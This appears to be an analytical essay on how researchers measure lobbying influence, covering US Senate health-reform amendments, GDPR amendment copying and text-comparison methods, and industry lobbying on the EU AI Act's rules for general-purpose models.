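log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bF* + *cX*

Here *p* is the probability that the senator offers the amendment, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. *F* is 1 if the group hosted a fundraiser for that senator and 0 if it didn't. *X* stands for the controls, which are other characteristics of the group and senator that might affect the outcome. The number *b* measures the link between fundraisers and amendments after accounting for the controls, and hosting a fundraiser multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*.

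In McKay's results, hosting a fundraiser multiplied the odds of a senator offering an amendment by between 3.5 and almost 4 (a *b* of roughly 1.25 to 1.4). Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. Multiplying the odds by four would raise a 2% chance to about 7.5%, nearly four times as much, but it would raise a 20% chance to 50%, only two and a half times as much.

The controls have to cover anything that could lead to both a fundraiser and an amendment. For example, a hospital chain with thousands of employees in a senator's state has good reason to support that senator, who would want to help the chain even without a fundraiser. The controls also have to cover the group's lobbying budget, because a group that can afford to host events can also afford lawyers who write usable amendments.

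Exeter's summary gives these figures for contributions:

| Outcome | Groups that did not contribute to committee members | Groups that contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences met in the chairman's mark | 22% | 41% |
| Share of requests met in the committee's report | 26% | 43% |
| Predicted probability of getting a requested amendment | 7% | 26% |

The first two rows show that contributors were already 19 percentage points ahead in the chairman's mark, before the committee had voted on any amendments, and 17 points ahead in the report that came out of the committee. If the two measures are comparable, the amendments did not widen the overall gap between contributors and other groups, even though contributors were much more likely to get the amendments they wanted (third row).

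The early lead has at least two possible explanations. Contributors may have influenced Baucus while he was drafting the mark, or they may have asked for things he already intended to include. He had set out his plans in a white paper in November 2008, and the committee's published options papers showed what it was considering. A group that endorsed an option the committee later adopted would count as successful without having changed anything. The first two rows therefore measure preference attainment, meaning whether groups got what they asked for. Requests for something absent from both the white paper and the options papers would be a better test of influence.

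### Did the senators already agree?

Donors tend to support politicians who share their views. A senator who has always wanted more money for vaccines may attract contributions and amendment requests from vaccine makers, but might have offered the same amendments without the contributions. Any match between a lobbyist's demand and a draft could likewise reflect views the drafter already held, but McKay's data allow more checks for this than most.

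Her first answer is that the comparison groups, which gave no money, were also lobbying the committee on the same bill at the same time, so the results don't simply reflect the difference between groups that lobby and groups that don't. But contributors may still have been closer to the senators they supported than the other groups were.

The timing of the contributions is more suggestive. Disclosure filings show that in 2008, before the November election, lobbyists working on health gave about $21,000 a week to members of the two Senate committees that later handled the reform. During the debate, they gave those members about $39,000 a week, while their contributions to other senators fell from about $44,500 a week to $37,000. Friendships and shared beliefs don't usually change that fast, so the lobbyists seem to have shifted their money because of the bill. However, lobbyists who did not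 work on health also increased their contributions to committee members, from about $13,000 a week to $19,000, so some of the rise may have had other causes. Even if lobbyists timed their contributions to win favours, the timing doesn't show that they received any.

McKay also found that contributions were more closely linked to outcomes at the amendment stage than in votes and floor debate, where more people were watching. Her theory predicts this. In *Stealth Lobbying, Stealth Contributions, and the Affordable Care Act* (2022), a chapter of her book, she argues that lobbying works best on matters that attract little public notice, because neither the senator nor the group has to defend the favour. But a similar pattern could arise if senators simply agreed with the groups. Offering an amendment is easy, while votes are subject to party pressure, so senators have more freedom at the amendment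 stage to help a group they agree with, whether or not it has contributed.

Her best evidence on this point is that contributions had a larger effect on whether a proposal was adopted when legislators showed no strong preference. If donors were only rewarding senators who already agreed with them, there is no obvious reason for the link to be stronger among the uncommitted. Some doubt remains because few senators ever express an opinion on an obscure Medicare billing rule, so one who had privately promised to help a local hospital would look uncommitted.

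Money can also affect amendments without changing a senator's mind. *Stealth Fundraising and Legislative Favors* (2022), another chapter of McKay's book, reports that House Republicans' campaign committee recommended in 2013 that members spend four hours a day phoning donors. A lobbyist who hosts a fundraiser saves a senator some of that time. On Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying subsidises allies, a senator who already liked the group's idea might use the time to get it drafted. The amendment would then exist because of the fundraiser, although nobody had traded anything. It is hard to distinguish this from a purchase using McKay's pairs, because both explanations predict more amendments for hosts.

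These checks make it unlikely that prior agreement explains the whole pattern, but they don't show how much of the fourfold difference in odds the fundraisers caused. They also apply only to groups with a financial link to a legislator. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* (Furnas, LaPira and Brock, 2025) reports surprisingly little overlap between organisations that lobby and those that spend on campaigns. Lobbyists' personal contributions provide a link for some of the other groups, but for many there may be no payment to find. A study of California's AI bills could use the same approach, since state legislators raise campaign money. The approach would be little help with the EU's code of practice, because its expert drafters do not run for office.

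### From amendment to law

Most of the 564 amendments did not enter the bill, so a group could get its amendment introduced and still gain nothing from the law. The committee adopted 41, about 7% of those filed and 30% of those considered. Adoption is harder to code than it seems, because Baucus also included some amendments in a revised version of his mark. The Senate Finance Committee's *Results of Executive Session* (2009) records that one by Senator Orrin Hatch, which would have let states decide whether to require people to have insurance, was added to the revised mark and later removed. Comparing Hatch's amendment only with the revised mark would therefore have wrongly counted it as a success.

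At the committee's last meeting on the bill, Hatch complained that "the real bill is currently being written behind closed doors". Senate leaders later merged the committee's bill with another committee's, which gave lobbyists another chance to add or remove provisions out of public view.

McKay reports in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, a conference paper, that amendments that lobbying groups supported were twice as likely as others to be accepted into the final law. The groups may have helped those amendments pass, or they may have backed changes that were likely to pass anyway, such as technical corrections. Even at twice the rate, only a small share may have been accepted. Some senators may have offered an amendment because they expected it to fail, which would please a donor without changing the policy.

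Munger objects more broadly that lobbying is like a tug of war in which the two sides mostly cancel each other out, so the money has little net effect. He may be right about the largest disputes in health reform, such as whether to create a public insurance plan, where insurers faced determined opponents. But the amendments McKay studied often had large benefits for one organisation and costs spread thinly over everyone else, and few people have a reason to organise against a change as small as an extra phrase in a Medicare rule.

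## The EU data protection law and amendments in the European Parliament

The closest European counterpart to the Senate's 564 health amendments is the record of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how companies and public bodies handle personal data. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the European Parliament adopted its version in March 2014, and the Council agreed on its own in June 2015. Parliament and the Council then negotiated the final law, which the EU approved in April 2016. The Commission proposed amending it in 2025. Researchers can compare the four versions from 2012 to 2016 with what lobbyists asked for, partly because some members of Parliament were so worried by the lobbying that they leaked the papers they had received.

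### Copied amendments

The privacy activist Max Schrems noticed that some members' amendments closely resembled papers by Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. In early 2013 he and the group OpenDataCity launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared leaked lobby papers with amendments word by word.

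LobbyPlag's best-known figures concern three British Conservatives. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*, a campaign briefing, reports that 25.45% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments contained lobbyists' text, as did 23.64% of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73% of Giles Chichester's. The decimals make these figures look more solid than they are. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints* counts 14 copied amendments for Harbour and 10 for Chichester, which implies they filed only about 55 and 44. LobbyPlag could also detect copying only from leaked papers, so the true shares may be higher.

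One copied amendment concerned consent. Under the Commission's draft, a person's consent was not a legal basis for using their data if there was a significant imbalance of power between the two sides, as between an employer and an employee. Harbour proposed a change that matched a paper from Amazon and eBay word for word. Other members filed the same text in two more committees, so a simple count of copied amendments includes this request three times.

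Members often edited what they copied. Harbour and a colleague took the American Chamber of Commerce's definition of "pseudonymous" data, which cannot be tied to a person without additional information, and added a clause that made it more favourable to companies. The banking federation wanted to turn the duty to appoint a data protection officer into a recommendation, but some liberal members proposed deleting the duty altogether. These members had evidently read the text and had views of their own, as Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help their allies would predict. Others may not have read it closely. In *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings 2013), LobbyPlag co-founder Marco Maas described a German member who had no idea where the wording of his amendment came from.

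The accused members' rivals replied, correctly, that privacy advocates copied too. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, a dissertation on the law's history, found that Eva Lichtenberger of the Greens and two Pirate Party members had copied extensively from the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and European Digital Rights (EDRi). Lichtenberger, one of the leading critics of the industry's influence, answered in Hastings that companies sent hundreds of submissions and campaign groups far fewer. That is a fair complaint about access, but in making it she concedes that copying alone doesn't show that a member has done anything unusual. In general, the left copied from civil rights groups and the right from multinational companies.

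LobbyPlag also rated more than 3,100 amendments from the Parliament's civil liberties committee, which led the work on the law. By its count, 1,263 (40%) weakened privacy, 943 (30%) strengthened it and 953 were neutral. Members differed by country as well as by party. For example, futurezone reports that 100 of the 193 amendments by Austrian members called for stronger protection and 57 for weaker protection.

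This was large-scale direction coding, but activists with a stake in the result did it, and some of the criteria left room for judgement. When LobbyPlag later rated governments' proposals in the Council, it counted ambiguous wording against privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland in top three EU countries for undermining data privacy*. Yet it rated amendments of unclear effect as neutral, according to The Irish Times' *Is data privacy in the EU facing a red alert situation?* Two coders could easily put the same vague clause in different categories. The totals also don't reflect how much each amendment mattered, and they include amendments that the Parliament later rejected.

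### What reached the final law

Hildén compared lobby papers with every version of the law to find out which lobbying positions survived. He read 20 papers from the Commission's 2009 consultation and 44 from its 2011 consultation, chosen to cover a wide range of sectors. He scored the 2011 papers from 1 (highly opposed) to 5 (highly in favour) on subjects such as sanctions, security and users' rights, then graded each institution's draft on the same scale.

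Businesses dominated the consultations, but the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society wanted. The Parliament's version was, on the whole, no weaker than the proposal. The Council moved towards the business position, and the final law resembled the Council's text more than the Parliament's. The number of papers a side submits is therefore a poor predictor of its success.

Hildén also ran plagiarism software on the Parliament's adopted changes, looking for shared phrases of at least six words with up to two small differences. The highest overlap was 16%, with EDRi's paper. The American Chamber of Commerce's paper overlapped by 12%, but when he read the matches, only one looked like real copying. Most of the others were phrases both texts had taken from the Commission's proposal. Far less copied text survived in the Parliament's version than LobbyPlag's findings on individual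 members might suggest.

However, the software could not detect deletions. In a clear gain for business, the Parliament dropped the rule on imbalances of power, as the American Chamber of Commerce and two financial associations had asked. The Council also removed it from the binding articles and left a weaker version in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law.

The Parliament may have resisted much of the lobbying partly because Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, while members were still working on the text. Hildén, drawing on several earlier studies, argues that privacy advocates used the scandal to push for stricter rules. The Parliament added an article restricting foreign courts' and authorities' access to Europeans' data, and a version of it is in the final law. Janciute, in another thesis on the reform,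 gives more weight to the Parliament's own political will to defend citizens' rights, which is compatible with the Snowden explanation.

The table follows six ideas that interest groups or regulators promoted early on, based on Hildén.

| Idea | Early supporters | Commission 2012 | Parliament 2014 | Council 2015 | Final law 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy by default (services start with the most private settings) | National data protection authorities; the consumer group BEUC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
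| Risk-based approach (some duties apply only when the risk is high) | American Chamber of Commerce; European Privacy Officers Forum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" instead of "explicit" consent | Microsoft; American Chamber of Commerce; market researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes, in a recital |
| "Reasonable expectations" test for reusing data | Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Yes, in a recital |
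| Lighter rules for pseudonymous data as a separate category | Business Software Alliance; American Chamber of Commerce; Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
| A say for employees over data use at work | Two trade union federations | No | Yes | No | No, though national law may allow it |

*Lobby In/Policy Out?*, a later article by Hildén (2021), concluded that interest representatives were the first to introduce key concepts in the law. The evidence for this is fairly good for the right to be forgotten and the right to move one's data to another service. Both appeared in BEUC's 2009 paper and then in the Commission's 2010 plan, before other groups attacked them in the next consultation. The evidence is poor for "unambiguous" consent, because industry was defending wording already in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

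The risk-based approach entered the law after lobbyists asked for it, but so many had asked that it is hard to attribute it to any one of them. Bits of Freedom's *the lobby tomy 7 not all roads lead to privacy* (2016) used freedom of information requests and found that Dutch banks, online shops and the hospitality industry had pressed officials for it. Even the royal academy of sciences seemed in favour. Another article in that series, which Hildén quotes, noted that the Dutch government's position resembled the lobbyists' letters but that officials might have settled on it before the letters arrived.

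As with SB 53's revenue floor, a weaker rule was not always what industry had asked for. The Commission proposed that companies report data breaches to the authorities within 24 hours, and the final law gives them 72. EDRi, a privacy group, had suggested 72 hours. The business groups in Hildén's study preferred no fixed deadline.

### Counting edits between drafts

Hildén had to read the drafts to see what had changed. Edit distance offers a way to measure the amount of change automatically. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, fills in a table much like the one in the Smith-Waterman method used on state bills, but it looks for the lowest cost instead of the highest score and has to account for both texts from beginning to end. If D(i, j) is the cost of turning the first *i* words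 of one draft into the first *j* words of the next, it is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1 (delete a word)
- D(i, j−1) + 1 (insert a word)
- D(i−1, j−1) + 0 if the two words are the same, or + 2 if they differ (keep or substitute a word)

The weights are the ones Hermansson and Cross (2016) used in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*. They point out that the method handles moved text badly. If a drafter moves a 100-word paragraph unchanged from Article 2 to Article 3, the algorithm records 100 deletions and 100 insertions, although the law's content is the same.

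Their own algorithm, DocuToads, treats the move as a single edit. It first builds a grid with one draft's words along the top and the other's down the side. Where two words match, the cell's value is one more than that of the cell diagonally above and to the left. All other cells are zero. An unchanged passage therefore appears as a diagonal of rising numbers, and a moved passage appears as the same kind of diagonal elsewhere in the grid. A deleted word leaves a column of zeros, an added word leaves a row of zeros, and a substitution leaves both.

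DocuToads then works back from the end of both texts to the beginning, choosing the step with the lowest penalty each time. Keeping a word has no penalty, a substitution or a move has a penalty of 1, and an addition or deletion has a penalty of 2. It ignores very short moves because words such as "the" appear so often. The penalties only determine the path, and DocuToads then counts the edits along it and lists where each one occurred.

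In the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, for example, the Commission wanted companies to hold only data that were "limited to the minimum necessary", and the Council changed this to "not excessive". DocuToads would count five edits, because turning the five words into two takes two substitutions and three deletions.

Hermansson and Cross tested the method on 20 EU laws whose substantive changes other researchers had coded by hand. They compared the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the final text of each law, which gave 60 pairs. A straight-line relationship with the hand coding accounted for 84% of the variation in DocuToads scores (R² = 0.84) and 73% of the variation in Levenshtein distance. The difference came mainly from a few texts in which large passages had been moved. For one education programme, the Levenshtein distance between the Council's and the Parliament's versions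 was 1,768 edits, while DocuToads counted 396.

The researchers also reread the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most. In 39 cases, both had found the same change but assigned it to different, neighbouring articles. In 15, DocuToads had found a substantive change that the coders had missed.

A second test used 66 German bills. Two political scientists, Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg, had counted by hand how many articles of each bill the parliament changed. DocuToads gave two very different results, depending on what it counted:

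| What DocuToads counted in each bill | R² with the hand count |
|---|---|
| Articles with more than 25 edits | 0.87 |
| All edited words | 0.26 |

The first count resembles the hand coding because both measure the number of changed articles, while the second measures the amount of rewriting. An article with thousands of edited words adds thousands to the word count but only one to the hand count, the same as a three-word change that the coders noticed. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that DocuToads miscounted the words. The 0.87 is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Hermansson and Cross chose the cutoff of 25 for giving the best fit on these same bills and did not report how well it would work on others.

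The cutoff can also miss important changes. The Council's five edits to data minimisation would not by themselves make the article count as changed. Neither would Karim's proposal to replace "shall" with "should" in the duty to appoint a data protection officer, a single edit that turns an obligation into a recommendation. Hermansson and Cross acknowledge that negations and altered numbers can greatly change a law's meaning in very few words. Edit distance is most useful for finding every change in a long text, which takes about half a minute for a typical German bill, but someone still has to read the changes to judge their direction.

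### Matching by meaning

Plagiarism software and edit distance cannot link a lobby paper to an amendment that makes the same request in different words. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used language models to look for such links, but their data cover the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term and so exclude the GDPR amendments of 2013.

Suresh and colleagues downloaded documents from the websites of associations, trade unions and campaign groups on the EU's lobby register, then trained a classifier to pick out position papers. On a hand-labelled sample, 95% of the documents it selected were position papers, but it found only 39% of the position papers in the sample. The resulting collection had 48,970 papers from 2,558 groups, and the researchers used ChatGPT to condense each paper to a few sentences. They did not include individual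 companies, which rarely publish such papers.

Amendments are hard to compare with position papers because they consist of legal text and seldom state their purpose. Suresh and colleagues gave a language model the old and new wording of each amendment and had it write the sentence a lobby group might use to ask for that change. The model correctly interpreted a switch from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation, the kind of change that edit distance undervalues. But it tended to produce false purposes when members deleted whole articles or added new ones, so the researchers excluded those amendments and kept 88,853 of 104,996. This exclusion is a serious gap because many of the changes that companies seek are deletions.

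A second model turned each summary into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. The score for a member and a lobby group is that of their single most similar pair of texts:

*A*(*m*, *l*) = max (**v**ₛ · **v**_d)

Here **v**ₛ is the vector for one of member *m*'s speeches or amendments, and **v**_d is the vector for one of group *l*'s papers. Both have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

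Two texts can score highly because they discuss the same subject, even if they disagree. A speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending data to the United States, scored 0.904 against a paper urging the Commission to reject it. For speeches, the team therefore added a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and discarded pairs where contradiction was more likely. This removed some clearly wrong matches but barely changed the overall accuracy.

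No list of true links between members and lobby groups exists, so Suresh and colleagues tested their scores against two substitutes: 8,754 pairs in which one had retweeted the other, and 1,365 pairs whose meetings appear in records from the following term. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a pair with a known link scores higher than a pair without one, and would be 0.5 for random guessing.

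| Method | Retweets | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches compared with papers | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Amendments compared with papers | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Number of amendments × number of papers | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The last row is a baseline that ignores the content of the texts and assumes that busy members have links with busy lobby groups. It does surprisingly well. For meetings, comparing the content of amendments and papers scores only about 0.05 higher.

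The results are also much more reliable for groups than for individuals. At the threshold the team chose, the method found 32.5% of the retweet links and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs. Very few pairs have a link, so if the test covered every pairing of the 666 members and 1,676 lobby groups with known Twitter accounts, the method would flag about 2,800 pairs with a retweet and 55,000 without one. The member and lobby group in some of those 55,000 pairs may well agree with each other, but a journalist couldn't treat a flag alone as proof that they do.

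The aggregate pattern was plausible. Environmental and social groups matched mostly with members on the left, and technology, farming and pharmaceutical groups with members on the right. This resembles what LobbyPlag found by comparing words, and could likewise be explained by persuasion or prior agreement. The score also doesn't account for dates, so a lobby group may have written its paper after the speech it matches. Suresh and colleagues define a link as a convergence of views, warn against reading it as influence, and decline to publish results for named members.

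### Who gets what they want

Studies of preference attainment skip the question of who copied from whom. To measure it for many laws at once, the political scientist Heike Klüver used text scaling, which places documents on a line according to how often they use each word. The usual program, Wordfish, models the expected number of times word *j* appears in document *i* as:

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

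The term αᵢ accounts for the document's length and ψⱼ for how common the word is. βⱼ measures how strongly the word separates documents at one end of the line from those at the other, and θᵢ is the document's position. If industry papers often use "burden" and consumer papers often use "consent", a draft that uses "burden" often will be placed near the industry papers. Klüver compared the positions of lobby groups with those of the Commission's early draft, its proposal and the final law to see which groups the text had moved towards.

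Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas criticised this approach in 2015, arguing that lobbying documents often don't meet its assumptions. Groups write different kinds of papers for different purposes, and their disagreements may not fit on a single scale. A company might want strict security rules but weak consent rules. Klüver published a reply defending the method. Other evidence supports the critics, at least for laws. Hermansson and Cross report that Wordfish results matched hand coding on only nine of the 20 EU laws described earlier when researchers used it to judge whether the Council or the Parliament had come closer to the final text. Legal drafting is so formulaic that opposing versions of a clause use nearly the same words. Hildén chose to read the papers himself partly because word frequencies cannot reliably place a position paper and a regulation on the same scale.

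Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 laws that the Commission had proposed between 2008 and 2010. They found that business groups often lost and were less successful than citizen groups, which surprised many people who study Brussels. They argued that the Commission and Parliament often want more regulation, which leaves business defending the status quo. In a 2019 book, they reported that business did especially badly on issues with a high public profile, as Hildén notes, but was good at winning loopholes.

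The GDPR partly fits this pattern. The Snowden scandal gave the law a high profile, and business lost some of the largest fights in Parliament, though it won exceptions there and more in the Council. But in his master's thesis, *Lobbying success in EU digital policy*, Keane (2020) compared what lobby groups wanted with what they got on the GDPR and a cybersecurity law, and found that private interests did better than public ones. He covered only those two laws and a handful of groups, so his result could be an exception to the wider pattern.

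Results like these also depend on the text used for comparison. The Commission proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover and the final law allows up to 4%, so companies that wanted lower fines ended up with a higher maximum than the one proposed. The Council's "not excessive" wording on data minimisation is harder to classify. It was a win for business compared with the Commission's draft, but no change from the 1995 directive, the law then in force, which had used the same words.

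## The EU AI Act from proposal to adopted text, 2021 to 2024

The choice of baseline matters even more for the EU AI Act than for the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports. Negotiators reached a deal in trilogue in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. On some subjects the adopted text is stricter than the Commission's proposal but laxer than Parliament's version, so people who compare it with different drafts reach opposite conclusions about whether the rules were weakened.

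The Commission adapted its approach from product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, a company has to show that the system meets a set of requirements, much as a toymaker has to show that a toy is safe. Annex III of the Act lists many uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

### General-purpose models in successive drafts

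Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the proposal contained nothing on general-purpose models. The proposal's duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write poems or sort job applications, had no particular purpose. A company that turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but OpenAI would not have had to meet them for the model itself.

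Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the later changes version by version. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that the Act should not automatically apply to general-purpose systems. France chaired next, and its June 2022 text required providers to meet several of the high-risk requirements before putting such a system on the market, unless their instructions ruled out every high-risk use. In late September the Czech presidency kept the requirements but postponed them, leaving the Commission to decide how they would apply through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts after a law has passed. The Council's final position kept this arrangement, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

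OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week before the Council adopted that position. Parliament responded by adding a new category, the foundation model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition as a model "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. The table gives the decisive words of each version, and Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints the three institutions' texts side by side.

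| Version | Who has duties | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Providers of systems with a high-risk use | "intended purpose" |
| Council, December 2022 | Providers of general-purpose systems that could have a high-risk use | "as from the date of application of the implementing acts" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Providers of all foundation models, including open-source ones | "the identification, the reduction and mitigation of reasonably foreseeable risks" |
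| Adopted text, 2024: basic duties | Providers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-source ones | "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model" |
| Adopted text, 2024: extra duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" |

Compared with the 2021 proposal, the adopted text is clearly stronger, since model providers went from no duties to several. A comparison with the Council's position is much harder, because the Council had left most of the detail to a later act. Against Parliament's text, the codes point in different directions:

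- **Scope: weaker.** Parliament's duty to reduce risks covered every foundation model. The adopted duty covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.
- **Strength of duty: weaker for most models.** Their providers have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data.
- **Outside verification: mixed.** Parliament mentioned independent experts as one way to test a model. The adopted duties on providers leave this out, but the AI Office can evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so.
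- **Disclosure: mixed.** Providers no longer have to enter every foundation model in an EU database. The public summary of training data, however, now covers all the content used and not just copyrighted material.
- **Enforcement: stronger.** The maximum fine rises from €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3%.

Wang lists external audits among the duties that negotiators weakened or deleted, but Parliament's text had mentioned using independent experts only as an example of a suitable method.

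The threshold for systemic risk also moved in the last weeks. Wang reports that a compromise text of November 20 set it at 10^26 and that negotiators lowered it to 10^25 in December, which brought in more models. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe 10^25 as a reported middle ground between demands for 10^24 and 10^26 from Parliament and the Commission. On this point the final talks made the rule stricter. Wang objects that only GPT-4 was above the line at the time. That was a fair description of 2023, but training runs have grown since, and many more models now exceed the threshold. (The thesis also describes it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The Act counts the total for the whole training run.)

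Negotiators were still settling how to treat open-source models two days before the deal. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated December 6, exempted models with public weights and an open licence from most duties, but not from the training-data summary or the systemic-risk duties. The copyright policy requirement was in square brackets, which EU negotiators use for unsettled wording. The adopted text applies that requirement to open-source providers too.

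### What companies and governments asked for

Much of the evidence on companies' demands comes from freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that, by itself, "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and expressed concern that the proposed wording would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. The table compares this and other demands, mostly from Wang's thesis, with the adopted text.

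| Who asked | Demand | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2022 | No high-risk status by default | Granted |
| Google, June 2022 | Documentation and information for downstream companies, but not the main burden; exemptions for open-source and research models | Largely granted, but with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Google, October 2023 | No separate tiers of models | Refused |
| Microsoft, October 2023 | Stricter rules only above a computing threshold | Granted |
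| Microsoft, October 2023 | No public summary of copyrighted training data | Refused |
| Mistral, November 2023 | Rules only for the most powerful models; no duty to disclose training data | First partly granted, second refused |
| Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Regulate applications, not models | Refused |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models | Largely refused |

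The three governments' joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with model cards to describe each model. The law instead sets binding duties, though providers can use a code of practice to show compliance. Meta also opposed the training-data summary, bringing the number of companies against it to at least three, but the final requirement was broader than Parliament's version.

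By this measure of preference attainment, Microsoft and OpenAI did better than Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the governments that supported those two companies. This doesn't show that Microsoft and OpenAI had more influence, because Microsoft had asked for something close to what the negotiators were already discussing, and the idea of a computing threshold could have come from elsewhere. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 had used a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as the EU compromise three weeks later.

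Perrigo and Wang reach opposite but compatible verdicts on Parliament's June 2023 text because they compare it with different things. Perrigo compares it with what OpenAI had requested. He wrote that the company's lobbying "appears to have been a success", because the text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI also told him that it supported the separate category of foundation models. Wang compares the text with the Council's more lenient drafts and treats it as a defeat for the large companies, because it gave foundation models new duties and open-source models no exemption. Wang also dates the white paper to May 2023 instead of September 2022, which makes the paper look like a failed last-minute appeal.

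Wang attributes the Council's decision in September 2022 to postpone the requirements to pressure from companies and their allies, but some of the evidence is too late to explain it. A US government paper from October and a November letter from 23 organisations, including Microsoft, both came after the Czech presidency had made the change. Google's objections from June and July came early enough to matter, and OpenAI's white paper may have been early enough too. The Council gave a different reason, saying it wanted member states to have the final say on how the requirements would apply. The November letter asked the Council to delete the whole section on general-purpose AI, but the Council kept it.

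Meeting counts are weak evidence of whose lobbying succeeded. Members of Parliament registered 287 meetings on the Act in 2023, according to Wang, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that 66% of such meetings were with corporate interests. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce met members most often, while OpenAI had seven meetings and Mistral three. In February, the same campaign group reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results", because both institutions had put off regulating general-purpose AI. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, but in June Parliament adopted the strictest version of the rules on general-purpose models.

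### Start-ups, governments and large US companies

Wang's thesis mainly asks why the EU resisted the large US companies until June 2023 and then gave way by December. Wang uses process tracing, a method of reconstructing a sequence of events and checking whether each step fits a proposed cause. Wang attributes the change mostly to two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which worked through their national governments.

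Wang tests three explanations for the start-ups' success. The evidence is strongest for the first, privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups counted 12 high-level meetings between Aleph Alpha and the German government from June to November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's state secretary for digital affairs. He had supported regulating AI while in office, but in October 2023 he warned that the Act could kill Mistral. The second explanation is that the start-ups had a better argument. Wang rejects it because they and the US companies made much the same case about European competitiveness. The third is that governments found the start-ups more credible because they were European. Wang thinks this is plausible but has only indirect evidence.

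The order of events fits the theory fairly well. In 2022, Germany backed a Council position that included binding requirements for general-purpose systems, though it asked for unspecified improvements (Council of the EU, *Statement by Germany*, 2022). Mistral started in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha had done little lobbying before June. On November 9, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding rules for foundation models, and negotiations stalled. Their joint paper followed on November 19, and the next day's compromise text included the model cards it had proposed.

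But Germany was responding to different texts in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it could support requirements that the Commission would work out later with the member states. In 2023 it faced Parliament's much more detailed duties, and it now had a national AI company that it hoped would compete with OpenAI. In its meetings, Aleph Alpha may simply have supplied arguments to ministers who already wanted lighter rules, which would fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists subsidise their allies. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) found that businesses responding to the Commission's consultations favoured laxer rules than other groups did, especially in countries with strong AI industries. That pattern existed before either start-up began lobbying in earnest.

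The claim that only the start-ups had access to national governments is weaker still. Wang found few records of US companies lobbying these governments directly, but such meetings often leave no public record. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes. It also reports that Google and Meta had representatives on the French government's committee on generative AI, alongside O and Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch. The campaign groups blame the start-ups and the large companies together, which fits these records better than the view that the two sides competed and the start-ups won.

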